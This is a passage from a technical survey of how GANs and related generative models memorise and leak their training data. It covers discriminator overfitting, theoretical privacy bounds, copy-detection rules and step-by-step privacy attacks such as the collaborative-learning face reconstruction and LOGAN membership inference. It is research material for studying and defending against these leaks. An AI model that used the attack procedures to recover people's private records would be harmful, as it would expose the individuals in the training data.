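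There are at least two plausible reasons for the loss. Brock and colleagues note that a confident, correct discriminator gets almost no gradient from real data, which is the effect in the one-record example. The other reason is that the generator receives only the slope of the discriminator's score at synthetic images, even if the discriminator is certain about a photograph. Unless a synthetic image comes close enough for that slope to lead to the photograph, the detail the discriminator has stored about it has no effect.

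A discriminator that recognises nearly all training images but only half of the others can itself be used directly for membership inference. *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?* (2025), which trains models to produce synthetic location traces, warns developers not to release a discriminator trained without privacy protection.

The gap between the two networks also appears on small datasets. Gulrajani and colleagues trained large Wasserstein GANs on 1,000 handwritten digits and found that the critic overfitted faster than the generator. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) used as few as 50 CIFAR-10 images. The GAN's samples were closer to a training image than to a held-out one 83.6% of the time, which is unlikely by chance (p = 0.011). Yet no sample came within a quarter of the typical spacing between training images, so the generator had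 overfitted without copying. In the same experiments, a VAE, which trains directly on real records, also produced no copies on slightly larger subsets, so the generator's indirect access to the data may not explain why it didn't copy.

A generator can also leak patients' identities without copying their scans. *Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task* (2026) reports on a competition in which teams generated synthetic medical scans and the organisers measured what leaked. One StyleGAN2 generator did not reproduce individual scan slices, but it retained the identities of the training patients almost completely. Across eleven configurations, the patient re-identification score stayed between 0.97 and 1, where higher means more leakage. The entry with the best privacy score, a small GAN with a deliberately weak discriminator, scored 0.16. Its team had also stopped training early and penalised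 steep slopes in the discriminator, so the low score can't be attributed to the weak discriminator alone.

Restraining the discriminator usually lowers image quality. When Brock and colleagues applied the same kind of slope penalty to BigGAN at the penalty's default strength, the model's Inception Score, a measure of image quality, fell by 45%. At a tenth of that strength, it fell by 20%. None of the restraints they tried closed the gap between training and held-out images.

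### Reconstructing a stranger's face

The strongest demonstration of how much a generator can learn at second hand is an attack. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, targeted collaborative learning, in which several participants train a shared classifier without pooling their data. Each participant downloads the shared parameters, trains on private data, and uploads the changes. An attacker who takes part can do the following:

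1. Download the current classifier and use a copy of it as the discriminator of a private GAN.
2. Train a generator to produce images that the classifier assigns to the victim's class, for example the digit 3.
3. Label those images as some other class, train the shared classifier on them, and upload the result.
4. Wait for the victim's next round of training. The victim's own data now have to teach the classifier the difference between real 3s and the attacker's fakes, so the parameters pick up finer detail about the 3s. Then repeat.

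Hitaj and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits and on 400 photographs of 40 people's faces. In one test, 40 honest participants each held pictures of one person, and the attacker had no data. The attacker's generator still produced a recognisable likeness of the victim's face. In the digit experiments, good images began to appear once the shared model's accuracy reached 80%, and step 3 made them noticeably sharper. Noise heavy enough to stop the attack also stopped the classifier from learning.

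Hitaj and colleagues describe an attack in which their GAN "never sees the actual training set" and relies on what the discriminator has stored. Others cite the same lack of access as a reason to trust GANs.

However, the generator learned what a class looks like, which is not the same as recovering a record. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018) argues that the generated images resemble the training data only when all members of a class look alike, as pictures of one person do. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) adds that there is no evidence the method produces actual training images, or can tell a training image from another of the same class. Both points are fair, but when a class consists of one person's photos, an image of the class can still reveal that person's face. The attack also differs from ordinary GAN training because the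 attacker can cause the victim's model to reveal more.

### Students that never touch private data

Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, measured how much classifiers, rather than generators, leak about individual records. One method they tested, data-free knowledge distillation, passes on information in a way that resembles a GAN. A teacher classifier trains on private images. A generator then learns from the teacher's feedback to produce synthetic images, and a student classifier learns from those images and the teacher's predictions. Neither the generator nor the student receives a private image.

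The study used 500 CIFAR-10 images with wrong labels as test cases. These stand in for the most vulnerable records, because a model can only predict the wrong labels by memorising them. The study trained 32 models, with each test image in the private data of half of them, and ran a strong membership inference attack at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Training method | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
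|---|---|---|
| Directly on private images | 94.78% | 100% |
| Data-free distillation | 92.09% | 43.38% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for accuracy | 90.36% | 9.31% |
| Dataset distillation from public images | 80.42% | 0.18% |

Distillation more than halved the attack's success, so some information was lost along the indirect route, but the attack on the student still succeeded at over 400 times the rate of guessing. This leak was not visible in the synthetic images. One looked nothing like the private image it was compared with, yet the teacher's outputs for the two had a correlation of nearly 0.999. Zhao and Zhang suggest that such images trigger the teacher's memory of the private image, which the student then learns from the teacher's predictions.

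The last row of the table shows that an indirect route can also pass on very little. Dataset distillation creates a small set of synthetic images that train a network to behave like one trained on the real data. The version in the table starts from public images and adjusts them to match the teacher's early and middle stages of training, before the teacher has memorised the mislabelled images. The attack then did barely better than guessing, but accuracy fell considerably. When the same method started from private images, the attack's TPR was still only 1.51%, but the finished synthetic images were plainly recognisable as the private ones, so a low attack score is reassuring only if someone has also looked at the images.

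*SecretFan* narrows the route further by removing the gradient. The discriminator, here an ordinary classifier, only labels each row as real or synthetic. The program that writes the rows keeps those labelled real, mutates and recombines them, and submits the results to the classifier, which it retrains from time to time. Each label holds far less information than a gradient, but the search collects a great many of them. One of the three classifiers that *SecretFan* tries is a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a row by the stored records closest to it, so a synthetic row passes by being close to real people's rows.

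On the smallest table, with 303 heart patients, 7.2% of the synthetic rows (about 22) matched a real patient when one column, a measurement from the heart trace, was left out. On a larger table of bank customers, the highest figure was 1.1%. *SecretFan* has no comparison with patients outside the table, so the number of matches expected by chance is unknown. It acknowledges that private information could flow through the classifier's feedback, but does not test attacks on models trained with the synthetic data.

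## When a GAN generator ends up reproducing its training records

In theory, if both networks were perfect, thousands of rounds of training on a finite dataset would lead a GAN's generator to produce only the training records. Most real GANs stop well short of that, for reasons that are only partly reassuring.

### The ideal discriminator and the generator's best outcome

Hold the generator fixed. Let p_data(x) be the probability of record x in the real data and p_g(x) the probability that the generator produces it. V then adds up, over all possible records,

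p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_g(x) · log(1 − D(x))

An ideal discriminator can choose the best D(x) for each record separately. The expression a·log y + b·log(1 − y) has the slope a/y − b/(1 − y), which is zero at y = a/(a + b), so the best choice is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

If some combination of age and diagnosis makes up 3% of the real patients and 1% of the synthetic ones, the optimal discriminator D* scores it 0.75, and the generator can lower the GAN objective V by producing it more often.

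Goodfellow and colleagues put D* back into V and obtained

V(D*, G) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_g)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and log 2 if they have no records in common. The lowest possible V is therefore −log 4, or about −1.39, which a generator reaches only if its output matches the real distribution exactly. The ideal discriminator then scores every record 1/2.

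### The same result with a finite training set

In that proof, p_data describes the whole population. A training program has only n records, so in practice p_data is the empirical distribution, which gives each training record the probability 1/n and everything else zero. The rest of the derivation stays the same. If the generator produces a certain training record with probability q, then the ideal score for that record is

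D* = (1/n) / (1/n + q)

and the ideal score for any record outside the training set is 0. The ideal discriminator is now a lookup table of the training set, and V is lowest when the generator produces each training record with probability 1/n. So a perfectly trained GAN with unlimited capacity copies its data, just as the ideal denoiser in a diffusion model does.

If the records contain continuous measurements, a generator that had learned the population perfectly would almost never exactly reproduce a training record, so V would be 0, the worst possible value by this measure. The Wasserstein distance also favours memorisation. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, considered a high-dimensional bell curve whose records typically lie about 1 from the centre. Any sample of realistic size was at least 1.1 away from the curve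 it came from, whereas a generator that had memorised the sample would be almost 0 away from it.

Real training does not necessarily reach the optimum. D* is 0 everywhere except at the training records, so it is flat around nearly every synthetic record and gives the generator no direction to move in. The convergence proof avoids this problem by adjusting the probabilities p_g(x) directly, while real training adjusts the parameters of a network. Goodfellow and colleagues also warned that training the discriminator to completion on a finite dataset would make it overfit, which is one reason their algorithm alternates between briefly training each network.

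### Discriminators too small to store the data

A real discriminator has a limited number of parameters, p, so it can't memorize an arbitrarily large dataset. There are only so many meaningfully different discriminators with p parameters. Arora and colleagues used this to show that if the number of training records is larger than roughly p · log(p/ε) / ε², then with high probability every such discriminator's average score on the training set is within ε of its average score on the whole population.

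A small enough discriminator cannot tell the training set from the population. A generator that has learned the population therefore scores about as well as one that has memorised the data, so training no longer favours copying. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) similarly concludes that if the set of possible discriminators is small enough, a GAN generalises however large its generator is.

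Arora and colleagues also showed that the bound holds in every round of training, even though the program keeps reusing the same records. Their explanation is that V has two separate parts, and the part with the real records does not contain the generator. This is probably the closest thing in the theory to a formal version of the indirect access argument, but it has two limits:

- It needs more records than the discriminator has parameters. Modern discriminators often have millions of parameters and train on far fewer records than that.
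- It concerns average scores. If a generator reproduces one patient in ten thousand, the average barely changes, so the bound allows it.

A small discriminator also does not penalise copying, because it cannot distinguish the memorised training set, or any other sample of about the same size, from the population.

### Mode collapse

The best-known failure of GANs is *mode collapse*, in which the generator produces only a narrow range of outputs. Goodfellow and colleagues called it "the Helvetica scenario" and expected it if the generator trained too long without an update to the discriminator. The analysis by Arora and colleagues implies that it can also happen when training seems to have succeeded, because a discriminator of limited capacity can fail to detect that the generator's range is narrow.

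Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox to estimate how many distinct images a generator can produce. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because a set of N possibilities tends to produce a repeat after about √N draws. They generated a batch of images, had a program pick the 20 most similar pairs, and looked for duplicates by eye. For DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, a batch of about 400 celebrity faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. That suggests the generator can produce at most about 400², or 160,000, distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000 or so in the training set. Another GAN design, which also trains an encoder, needed batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million.

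The repeated faces were not copies of training images, as far as Arora and Zhang could see. So mode collapse and memorisation are different failures, and a collapsed generator can keep producing a face that belongs to nobody in the data. The extraction attack in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* treated a group of near-identical outputs as a sign of a stored training image, but a collapsed GAN would produce such groups even if it had not stored a training image.

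Mode collapse is not a reliable privacy safeguard, partly because enlarging the discriminator, the natural remedy, may make copying more likely. When Arora and Zhang did this, the variety of generated faces grew roughly in proportion before levelling off. But a larger discriminator can also store more of the training set, which brings training closer to the case in which copying lowers the generator's loss.

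### Stopping before the copying starts

Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, replaced the generator with a probability distribution that can take any shape, so that only the discriminator could prevent copying. They proved that with enough training this distribution converges to the training set.

On the way there, it can come close to the population. For a discriminator that always keeps up with the generator, they showed that after training time t the Wasserstein distance from the population is at most

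√d · (A/√t + B·t/√n)

where d is the number of values in a record, n is the number of records, A depends on how far the starting distribution is from the truth, and B grows very slowly with d. The first term shrinks as the model learns. The second grows as the peculiarities of this particular sample build up. Their sum is smallest at a time proportional to n^(1/3), and the error is then proportional to n^(−1/6), so a dataset 64 times as large halves the error and allows training to run four times as long. If both networks learn at the same speed, the error falls more slowly, as n^(−1/8).

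A generator that returns its training set is much less accurate than one stopped early. With n training records of d continuous columns, its distance from the population shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), so with 20 columns, halving that distance would take about a million times as many records. Early stopping therefore helps accuracy as well as privacy in this model.

They also estimated how long it takes to train the ideal Wasserstein critic, whose gradient points from each synthetic record to a real one. In high dimensions, this time grows at least nearly in proportion to the number of records. Similarly, Bonnaire and colleagues found that diffusion models start to copy after a number of training steps proportional to the size of the dataset. The critic estimate, however, assumes a simplified critic and a generator that already matches the population.

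The 2021 theorem shows only convergence to the training data, and only for a GAN without a generator network. A real generator might train unstably, collapse, or lack the capacity to store the data. Some authors cite the theorem for the claim that GANs either diverge or converge to their training data, but that wording is closer to *Generalization and Memorization* (Yang and E, 2020), which studied a different kind of model.

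Another obstacle to memorisation is that the generator has to learn to copy for every random input it might receive. Nagarajan, Raffel and Goodfellow, in *Theoretical Insights into Memorization in GANs*, trained a small GAN on just seven points, using a fixed set of random inputs. With few inputs, the generator reproduced the seven points on those inputs but produced a shapeless blob on new ones. It reliably returned the seven points on new inputs only when the training set of inputs reached about 50,000. They extrapolated that a dataset of 50,000 records might need around 100 million inputs. A typical CIFAR-10 run of 100,000 generator updates with 64 inputs each uses 6.4 million, so by this estimate it would end long before the generator had memorised everything. However, an experiment on seven points is weak evidence about photographs, and a generator can harm someone without memorising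 the whole dataset.

### What counts as a copy

The simplest rule counts a synthetic record as a copy if its distance to the nearest training record is below some threshold. The difficulty is that a short distance means little in a crowded part of the data. Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, use a relative rule instead, like the one that Bonnaire and colleagues applied to faces. It counts a generated record x̂ as memorised if

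‖x̂ − x₁‖² ≤ c · ‖x̂ − x₂‖²

where x₁ and x₂ are the nearest and second-nearest training records and c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A synthetic patient at distance 2 from one real patient and 10 from the next has a ratio of squared distances of 0.04, which looks like a copy. At distances of 2 and 2.5 the ratio is 0.64, and the synthetic patient is probably just a common type. The experiments in that paper are on diffusion and flow models, but the rule needs only samples and so works equally well for GANs.

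The rule misses near copies of repeated records. If a hospital table lists the same patient twice, a near copy of that record is equally close to both rows, so the ratio is 1. Some researchers use the average distance to several neighbours instead, which helps if the patient appears in only a few rows.

A picture of a few samples next to their nearest training images, like the one in the 2014 GAN paper, is weak evidence that a generator does not copy. If a generator copies a training image once in every thousand outputs, a grid of 25 samples has about a 2.5% chance of including a copy. Van den Burg and Williams note that pixel distance is also unreliable, because shifting a training image by a few pixels can make a different image the nearest one. They add that several published papers on generative models contain near copies in their sample grids.

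### How copying falls as the dataset grows

In *When do GANs replicate?*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021) looked systematically for copies. They trained BigGAN and StyleGAN2, two leading image GANs, in the standard way on subsets of three collections: celebrity faces (200 to 8,000 images), flowers (1,000 to 8,189) and bedrooms (200 to 30,000). They then drew 1,024 images from each trained generator and counted those whose pixel distance to a training image was below a threshold that matched human judgements of what counts as a copy.

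The generators copied many of their training images when the dataset was small. According to the supplement, *When does GAN replicate?* (2021), 89.75% of BigGAN's images and 63.08% of StyleGAN2's were near copies when the models were trained on 1,000 flower images, using the loosest threshold for a copy. Both generators learned about the flowers only through a discriminator. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the share of copies fell roughly exponentially as the number of training images grew.

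Both GANs kept producing copies of handwritten digits even when they trained on the full collection, which *When does GAN replicate?* attributes to how simple the digits are. By its measure of complexity, the whole digit collection is about as varied as 200 celebrity faces. Some of these copies may be coincidence, since two people can write nearly the same 1, and the study has no comparison with held-out digits. A hospital table with many rows but few columns may therefore be easier for a GAN to copy than its number of rows suggests.

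Image quality did not show whether a GAN was copying its training data. Human raters often scored the images highly when the dataset was tiny and the GAN was copying, lower at intermediate sizes, and higher again once there was enough data to learn from.

Feng and colleagues also offered a way to predict, from one small subset, how many training images are needed to hold copying below a chosen level. The median error was about 1,600 images, but the estimate for BigGAN on bedrooms was off by nearly 15 million. It is therefore safer for a developer to measure copying in the finished model than to rely on the forecast.

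The exponential curve also never reaches zero. If none of 1,024 samples is a copy, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or around 300 copies in a release of 100,000 synthetic records.

These results seem to conflict with *The Null Is the Hard Part*, which found no copies in the output of a GAN trained on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The two studies used different networks, data and definitions of a copy, so a developer can't infer a safe or unsafe dataset size from either one.

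### Samples closer to the training set than test images are

Outright copies become rare with larger datasets, but the generator's output may still resemble its training records too closely. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) compared BigGAN's output with real images that the model had not trained on. If the generator had learned only the population, its images should be about as far from the training set as new real images are.

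One study trained BigGAN on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. For comparison it used CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers had collected separately, because the original test set contains near duplicates of training images. Measured with the features of an image-recognition network, BigGAN's images were closer to the training set than the CIFAR-10.1 images were. This bias toward the training set was strongest for cars, ships and other man-made objects, which the GAN also learned most easily. Stopping training at a single point may therefore be too late for some kinds of record and too early for others.

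The gap that Bai and colleagues found depends on the comparison set, and it looked smaller with the original test images. Images can also be close in these features without being copies. *When does GAN replicate?* matched generated flowers to training images using features from the same kind of network, and a human rater rejected about 60% of BigGAN's supposed copies and 94% of StyleGAN2's. The gap is best read as a small average bias towards the training set, which is still the kind of signal a membership inference attack can use.

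They then tried to train the bias away. Their method, *memorisation rejection*, works like this:

1. The generator produces an image as usual.
2. The program finds the nearest training image. If the distance is below a threshold τ, it discards the generated image and draws another.
3. Only images that pass this check contribute to the generator's update. The discriminator still trains on all of them.

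The reasoning is that an image already very close to a real one is good enough, and pushing it closer only teaches the generator to copy. With τ up to 0.13, the bias shrank and FID hardly changed. Above that, image quality got worse, and even at 0.16 some of the bias remained. Training took about twice as long. A popular alternative is to alter images randomly so that the discriminator can't overfit to them. This improved image quality, but the model that used it showed the strongest bias of the three tested.

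Step 2 of memorisation rejection compares every synthetic image directly with the private records, and the result decides which images the generator learns from. The method makes the generator copy less, but it also lets real records influence the generator other than through the discriminator. The check runs only during training, so the finished generator can still produce a near copy unless someone filters its output as well.

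## What theory guarantees about samples from an ordinary GAN

Counting copies in a batch of samples tests for only one kind of leak, whereas a differential privacy guarantee would limit every attack. Lin and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions, samples from an ordinary GAN, trained without added noise, already have such a guarantee. But it is about as weak as the guarantee for publishing real records picked at random.

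### The theorem and its assumptions

The procedure they analysed has three steps:

1. The owner of m records draws k of them at random, with repeats allowed.
2. The owner trains a GAN on those draws in the usual way.
3. The generator produces n synthetic records. The owner publishes these and keeps the generator secret.

For any ε above 0, the published records are (ε, δ)-differentially private for any δ above

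n · Γ / (ε(1 − e^(−ε))) · (2Δ/m + τ) + 2ξ

Δ is the largest absolute score a discriminator can give. Γ measures how complicated a combination of discriminators must be to express the difference between two generators. τ combines the training errors, and ξ is a small allowance for unlucky draws in step 1. If the error terms are negligible, δ is of order n/m.

The proof needs three assumptions about the networks:

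- Discriminator scores stay between −Δ and Δ, and for every possible discriminator there is another that gives the opposite scores.
- The discriminator's parameters stay within a fixed range, and a small change in them changes the scores only slightly.
- For any two possible generators, take the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they give to a record. A weighted sum of discriminators, plus a constant, must be able to reproduce it.

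The assumption about probability ratios is the most demanding. It holds, for example, if the generators are invertible networks and the discriminators have two more layers than the generators. Most GAN generators are not invertible, because they turn a short list of random numbers into a much larger record.

It also rules out in advance the worst case, a generator that returns only its training records. The theory of ideal GANs predicts this outcome for a finite dataset. Here it is excluded because a weighted sum of bounded scores is itself bounded, so no permitted generator can produce a record that another permitted generator could never produce.

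### How the proof works

Two GANs are trained on datasets that differ in one record. The distance between two distributions is measured here as the largest difference any possible discriminator can produce between their average scores.

1. *The datasets are close.* One record makes up 1/m of the dataset, and swapping it can change its score by at most 2Δ. The distance between the datasets is therefore at most 2Δ/m.
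2. *Each generator is close to its own dataset.* With probability at least 1 − ξ, the distance is at most τ/2. This allows for a generator that is not flexible enough, for training that stops short of the best generator, and for k draws that don't perfectly represent the dataset.
3. *The generators are close to each other.* Going from one generator to its dataset, across to the other dataset and on to the other generator covers a distance of at most τ/2 + 2Δ/m + τ/2.
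4. *Close scores imply close probabilities.* The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities. The assumption about ratios turns the distance from step 3 into a limit on this divergence, added up in both directions, of Γ(2Δ/m + τ). For n independent samples, the limit is n times as large.
5. *Close probabilities imply differential privacy.* Call an output revealing if it is more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other. Each revealing output adds at least ε(1 − e^(−ε)) times its own probability to the divergence. Since step 4 limits the total, it also limits how probable revealing outputs can be. That limit is δ.

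### What the bound is worth in numbers

Suppose Γ = 1, Δ = 1, ε = 1 and m = 10,000, and ignore the error terms. Then ε(1 − e^(−ε)) is 0.632, so each published sample adds 0.0002/0.632, or about 0.0003, to δ.

Lin and colleagues compared their bound with a clearly non-private procedure, in which the owner publishes n randomly chosen records out of the m real ones. This procedure satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = n/m, the chance that a given patient's record is published.

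| Records published | GAN samples: δ at ε = 1 | Real records: δ at ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 3,160 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | No guarantee | 1 |

A δ of 1 allows any leak, so the bound guarantees nothing beyond about 3,160 samples. A hospital that wanted to replace 10,000 real records with 10,000 synthetic ones would get no guarantee. For smaller releases, the guarantee at ε = 1 is about three times weaker than the one for publishing patients' actual files. The GAN may well leak less than the bound allows, but the theorem doesn't show this.

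A larger ε doesn't make the bound useful. The GAN's δ drops below n/m once ε passes about 2.2, but then falls only in proportion to 1/ε. For 1,000 samples, a δ of one in a million would require an ε of about 200,000, which gives no protection.

Lin and colleagues showed that, for a single sample and a tiny ε, δ cannot shrink faster than 1/m. With Δ = 1, no training error and ε = 0, there are datasets for which δ is at least 0.0001, the same as for publishing one real record. They therefore call their rate tight, but this ignores how the bounds depend on ε. The lower bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.0001, and at that ε the upper bound on δ is about 20,000. So privacy at ε = 1 could still be much better than the theorem guarantees.

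The table also makes the guarantee look stronger than it is, because it uses optimistic values. One part of τ shrinks only as 1/√k. With 6.4 million draws (100,000 batches of 64) and ξ = 0.00001, that part alone is at least 0.0076, or 38 times the 0.0002 that comes from swapping a record. The theorem would then guarantee nothing beyond about 80 samples, even without counting another part of τ that grows with the number of discriminator parameters.

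Setting Γ and Δ to 1 is also a generous assumption. It implies that no possible generator is more than e² (about 7.4) times as likely as another to produce any given record, so a single sample would satisfy ε = 2 and δ = 0 however the generator was trained. Real generators can differ far more than that, and δ grows in proportion to Γ times Δ.

### The proof does not use indirect access

The proof does not depend on withholding real records from the generator. Step 2 requires only that the generator end up close to its training data, as judged by discriminators of limited power, so a generator that learned by reconstructing real records would also satisfy it if it ended up equally close. The guarantee comes from generalisation, meaning that one record among m barely changes what the generator learns to match.

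Adversarial training aims for this closeness, so the argument suits GANs better than other models. But that is because of the training objective, and it would still be true if the generator saw every record.

A diffusion model's loss, unlike a GAN generator's, does contain the real records. Wei, Kreačić and colleagues (2023), in *On the Inherent Privacy Properties of Discrete Denoising Diffusion Models*, analysed such models for categorical tables, again without noise added for privacy. For a model trained on m records that releases n samples, they found a δ of order n/m, the same order as for GANs. They also pointed out that this is no better than publishing a random selection of the data.

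Wei and colleagues could say more about individuals because they bounded the leakage for each record in a particular dataset. Records unlike the rest leak more. Most of the leakage occurs in the last few denoising steps, and a sample released while still noisy would have a δ closer to n/m². They also constructed a dataset in which nearly all records are identical and two differ from the rest. Removing one of those two changes a perfectly trained model's output enough that, at ε = 0.04, δ must be at least 1/(6m).

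The matching orders show that a generator can get this kind of guarantee even when it trains directly on real records. GANs and diffusion models may still leak differently in practice, because the theorem for diffusion models has its own assumptions, chiefly that the denoising network is close to ideal.

### A limit on membership inference

Lin and colleagues also bounded how well membership inference can work against a generator. Their attacker can draw unlimited samples, and so knows exactly how likely the generator is to produce any record, but never sees the generator's parameters. Given a record, the attacker must decide whether it came from the training data or is a new one from the population.

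They assumed that training lands on a particular set of parameters with a probability that depends on how well those parameters fit the training records. Given the finished generator, a training record then has the same distribution as a synthetic one. The attacker's problem becomes a choice between two distributions, the generator's and the population's. How well anyone can do that depends on their *total variation distance* d, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of records:

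TPR ≤ FPR + d

AUC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2

If d is 0.1, the AUC is at most 0.595, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. But the same d allows an attack that finds 10.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, about a hundred times as many as guessing would find.

These two limits hold for any generative model, not just GANs. A model that copies its training records has a d near 1, so the limits allow a near-perfect attack. A model can also have a large d without storing anyone's record. For instance, a generator that has collapsed onto half of the population has a d of 0.5 and an AUC limit of 0.875, even if it models that half accurately and copies nobody's record.

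For GANs, Lin and colleagues used the result behind step 2 to show that d shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/4) if the other training errors are negligible. Halving the limit on d therefore takes 16 times as many records. This agrees with earlier experiments in which attacks on GANs got weaker as the training set grew.

However, the constant in front of m^(−1/4) seriously weakens the guarantee. For a very small discriminator with 10,000 parameters, and with the other constants set to 1, the limit on d falls below 1, and so becomes informative, only when there are more than about ten billion training records.

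Lin and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They say their assumption about the trained parameters is unlikely to hold strictly in practice, and that some of the assumptions about the networks don't fit every GAN. The bounds also contain quantities that are hard to estimate, such as the optimisation error, so an owner can't compute the guarantee for a particular GAN. They conclude that a meaningful guarantee requires differentially private training.

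### From privacy to generalisation

*Generalization in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) had connected privacy and generalisation in the other direction, proving that the discriminator generalises if its training is differentially private.

If training satisfies ε-differential privacy and scores lie between 0 and 1, swapping one training record changes the discriminator's expected score on any record by at most e^ε − 1. The *generalisation gap*, the difference between the discriminator's average score on its training records and on the population, has the same bound. At ε = 0.1 the gap is at most about 0.11. At ε = 1 the bound is 1.72, which is uninformative because the scores can't differ by more than 1.

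This theorem assumes privacy, so it guarantees nothing about an ordinary GAN. Lin and colleagues also objected to its measure of generalisation. A discriminator that returns 0 for every record has no generalisation gap, even if the generator copies the training set. They argue that a useful measure has to compare the generated distribution with the real one.

The objection applies to the theorem more than to the accompanying experiments. Wu and colleagues trained DCGANs, without differential privacy, on half of a set of 13,233 face photographs. They then used the trained discriminator's score to guess which photographs were in that half. In some of the GANs, they limited how steeply the discriminator's score could change, either by clipping its weights or by rescaling them (*spectral normalisation*).

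| Discriminator | Generalisation gap | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 0.581 | 0.729 |
| Weight clipping | 0.113 | 0.501 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.106 | 0.506 |

With either restraint, the gap shrank and the attack did about as well as guessing. On breast tissue images, which resemble each other much more than faces do, the attack reached only 0.531 even against the unrestrained GAN.

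These figures are evidence that an overfitted discriminator leaks and that restraining it helps. They are weaker evidence about synthetic data, because the attacker had access to the discriminator. When the attacker instead had to build a substitute discriminator, using 30% of the photographs from each half, the AUC against the unrestrained GAN was 0.549.

### Newer theorems

Most of the progress since 2021 has come from studying models much simpler than a GAN. In *On the Formal Privacy Guarantees of Synthetic Data*, Neunhoeffer, Latner and Drechsler considered a single column of numbers. The owner fits a bell curve to the column without adding noise, then publishes random draws from it. If the curve's spread is public, each draw is the column's average plus random noise, which is a standard differentially private way to publish an average.

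The guarantee can be strong. With values limited to four standard deviations from zero, 10,000 real records and 1,000 synthetic ones, their formula gives an ε of about 0.13 at a δ of one in a million. For the same numbers of records, the GAN theorem gives ε = 1 and δ = 0.32.

The simple model does so much better because it learns only an average from the data, so it cannot store any one person's record. Its privacy loss still grows with each synthetic record and becomes unlimited if the column has no spread. If the owner has to estimate the spread from the data, the size of the guarantee depends on the private records, so publishing that size would itself leak information. Neunhoeffer and colleagues leave open whether more flexible models can have such guarantees.

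A diffusion sampler also adds random noise as it generates. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) uses this noise and modifies the ideal denoiser, a formula that averages the training records directly, to limit how much each record can affect a step. The privacy loss of each denoising step can then be calculated, and the total is a certified (ε, δ) bound. The loss rises steeply around the point where the content of the image takes shape. This sampler uses real records at every step and still has a formal guarantee, because the noise is large enough to hide each record's limited contribution. A standard GAN has no equivalent, since its only randomness is the input z, and the network can turn any z into a near copy of a training record.

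Other results show that keeping the generator secret can strengthen an existing privacy guarantee. *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2025) studied linear regression models that already had noise added to their parameters. Publishing a few outputs from secret random inputs leaked less than publishing the model. But if the attacker could choose the input, a single output could leak as much as the whole model. This is a reason for an owner of synthetic data to publish a fixed table rather than a service that lets users choose the input z.

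The natural worry is that an attacker with enough samples could work out the generator anyway. Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release*, proved that this need not happen for linear generators. Even endless samples reveal only how the output columns vary together, and many different parameter settings produce the same pattern. When one record has little influence, the privacy loss shrinks by a factor of at most about

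2R² / (2R² + d − 1)

where R is the size of the parameters before the noise is added and d is now the number of random inputs. With R = 1 and d = 10 the loss falls to about 18% of the model's own, but with R = 10 it stays at about 96%. With no limit on R, there is no guaranteed gain. An attack on small VAEs trained with DP-SGD showed a similar pattern, in that its success levelled off as the number of samples grew, and at a lower level for models with more random inputs.

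In both theorems, the bound is a multiple of a privacy loss that is finite because noise was added to the parameters. An ordinary GAN has no such noise, so it has no finite loss to start from. The same problem applies to *stability* bounds, which limit how much one record can change a trained model. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) uses these bounds to compare models trained with DP-SGD.

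## Attacks that detect or recover a GAN's training records

The theoretical bounds on ordinary GANs are too loose to show how much a particular model leaks. A successful attack shows that the model leaks at least as much as the attack reveals, but a failed one may only mean that nobody has tried a better attack. Success depends mostly on whether the attacker has the discriminator, the generator or only some synthetic records. Nearly all the success rates below come from experiments published between 2017 and 2023, on GANs that were current then.

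### Attackers who hold the discriminator

In *LOGAN*, Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017) published the first membership inference attacks on generative models. Their strongest attack needs no training. The attacker has the discriminator and a pool of records that includes the training set, and knows how many records the training set has.

1. The attacker runs every record in the pool through the discriminator.
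2. The attacker sorts the records by score.
3. The attacker declares the top n to be members.

"LOGAN: Membership Inference Attacks Against Generative Models" describes an attack that picks the images a GAN's discriminator rates most likely to be real. The attack was tested on DCGANs trained on a random tenth of two image collections: 1,323 of 13,233 face photographs, and 6,000 of 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. In both cases every image it picked was a training image, whereas guessing would have been right 10% of the time. On 88,702 retina photographs, the attack was right 95% of the time, against 20% for guessing. That result is harder to interpret because the training images were the ones that showed moderate or severe eye disease, so the discriminator may partly have been recognising diseased eyes.

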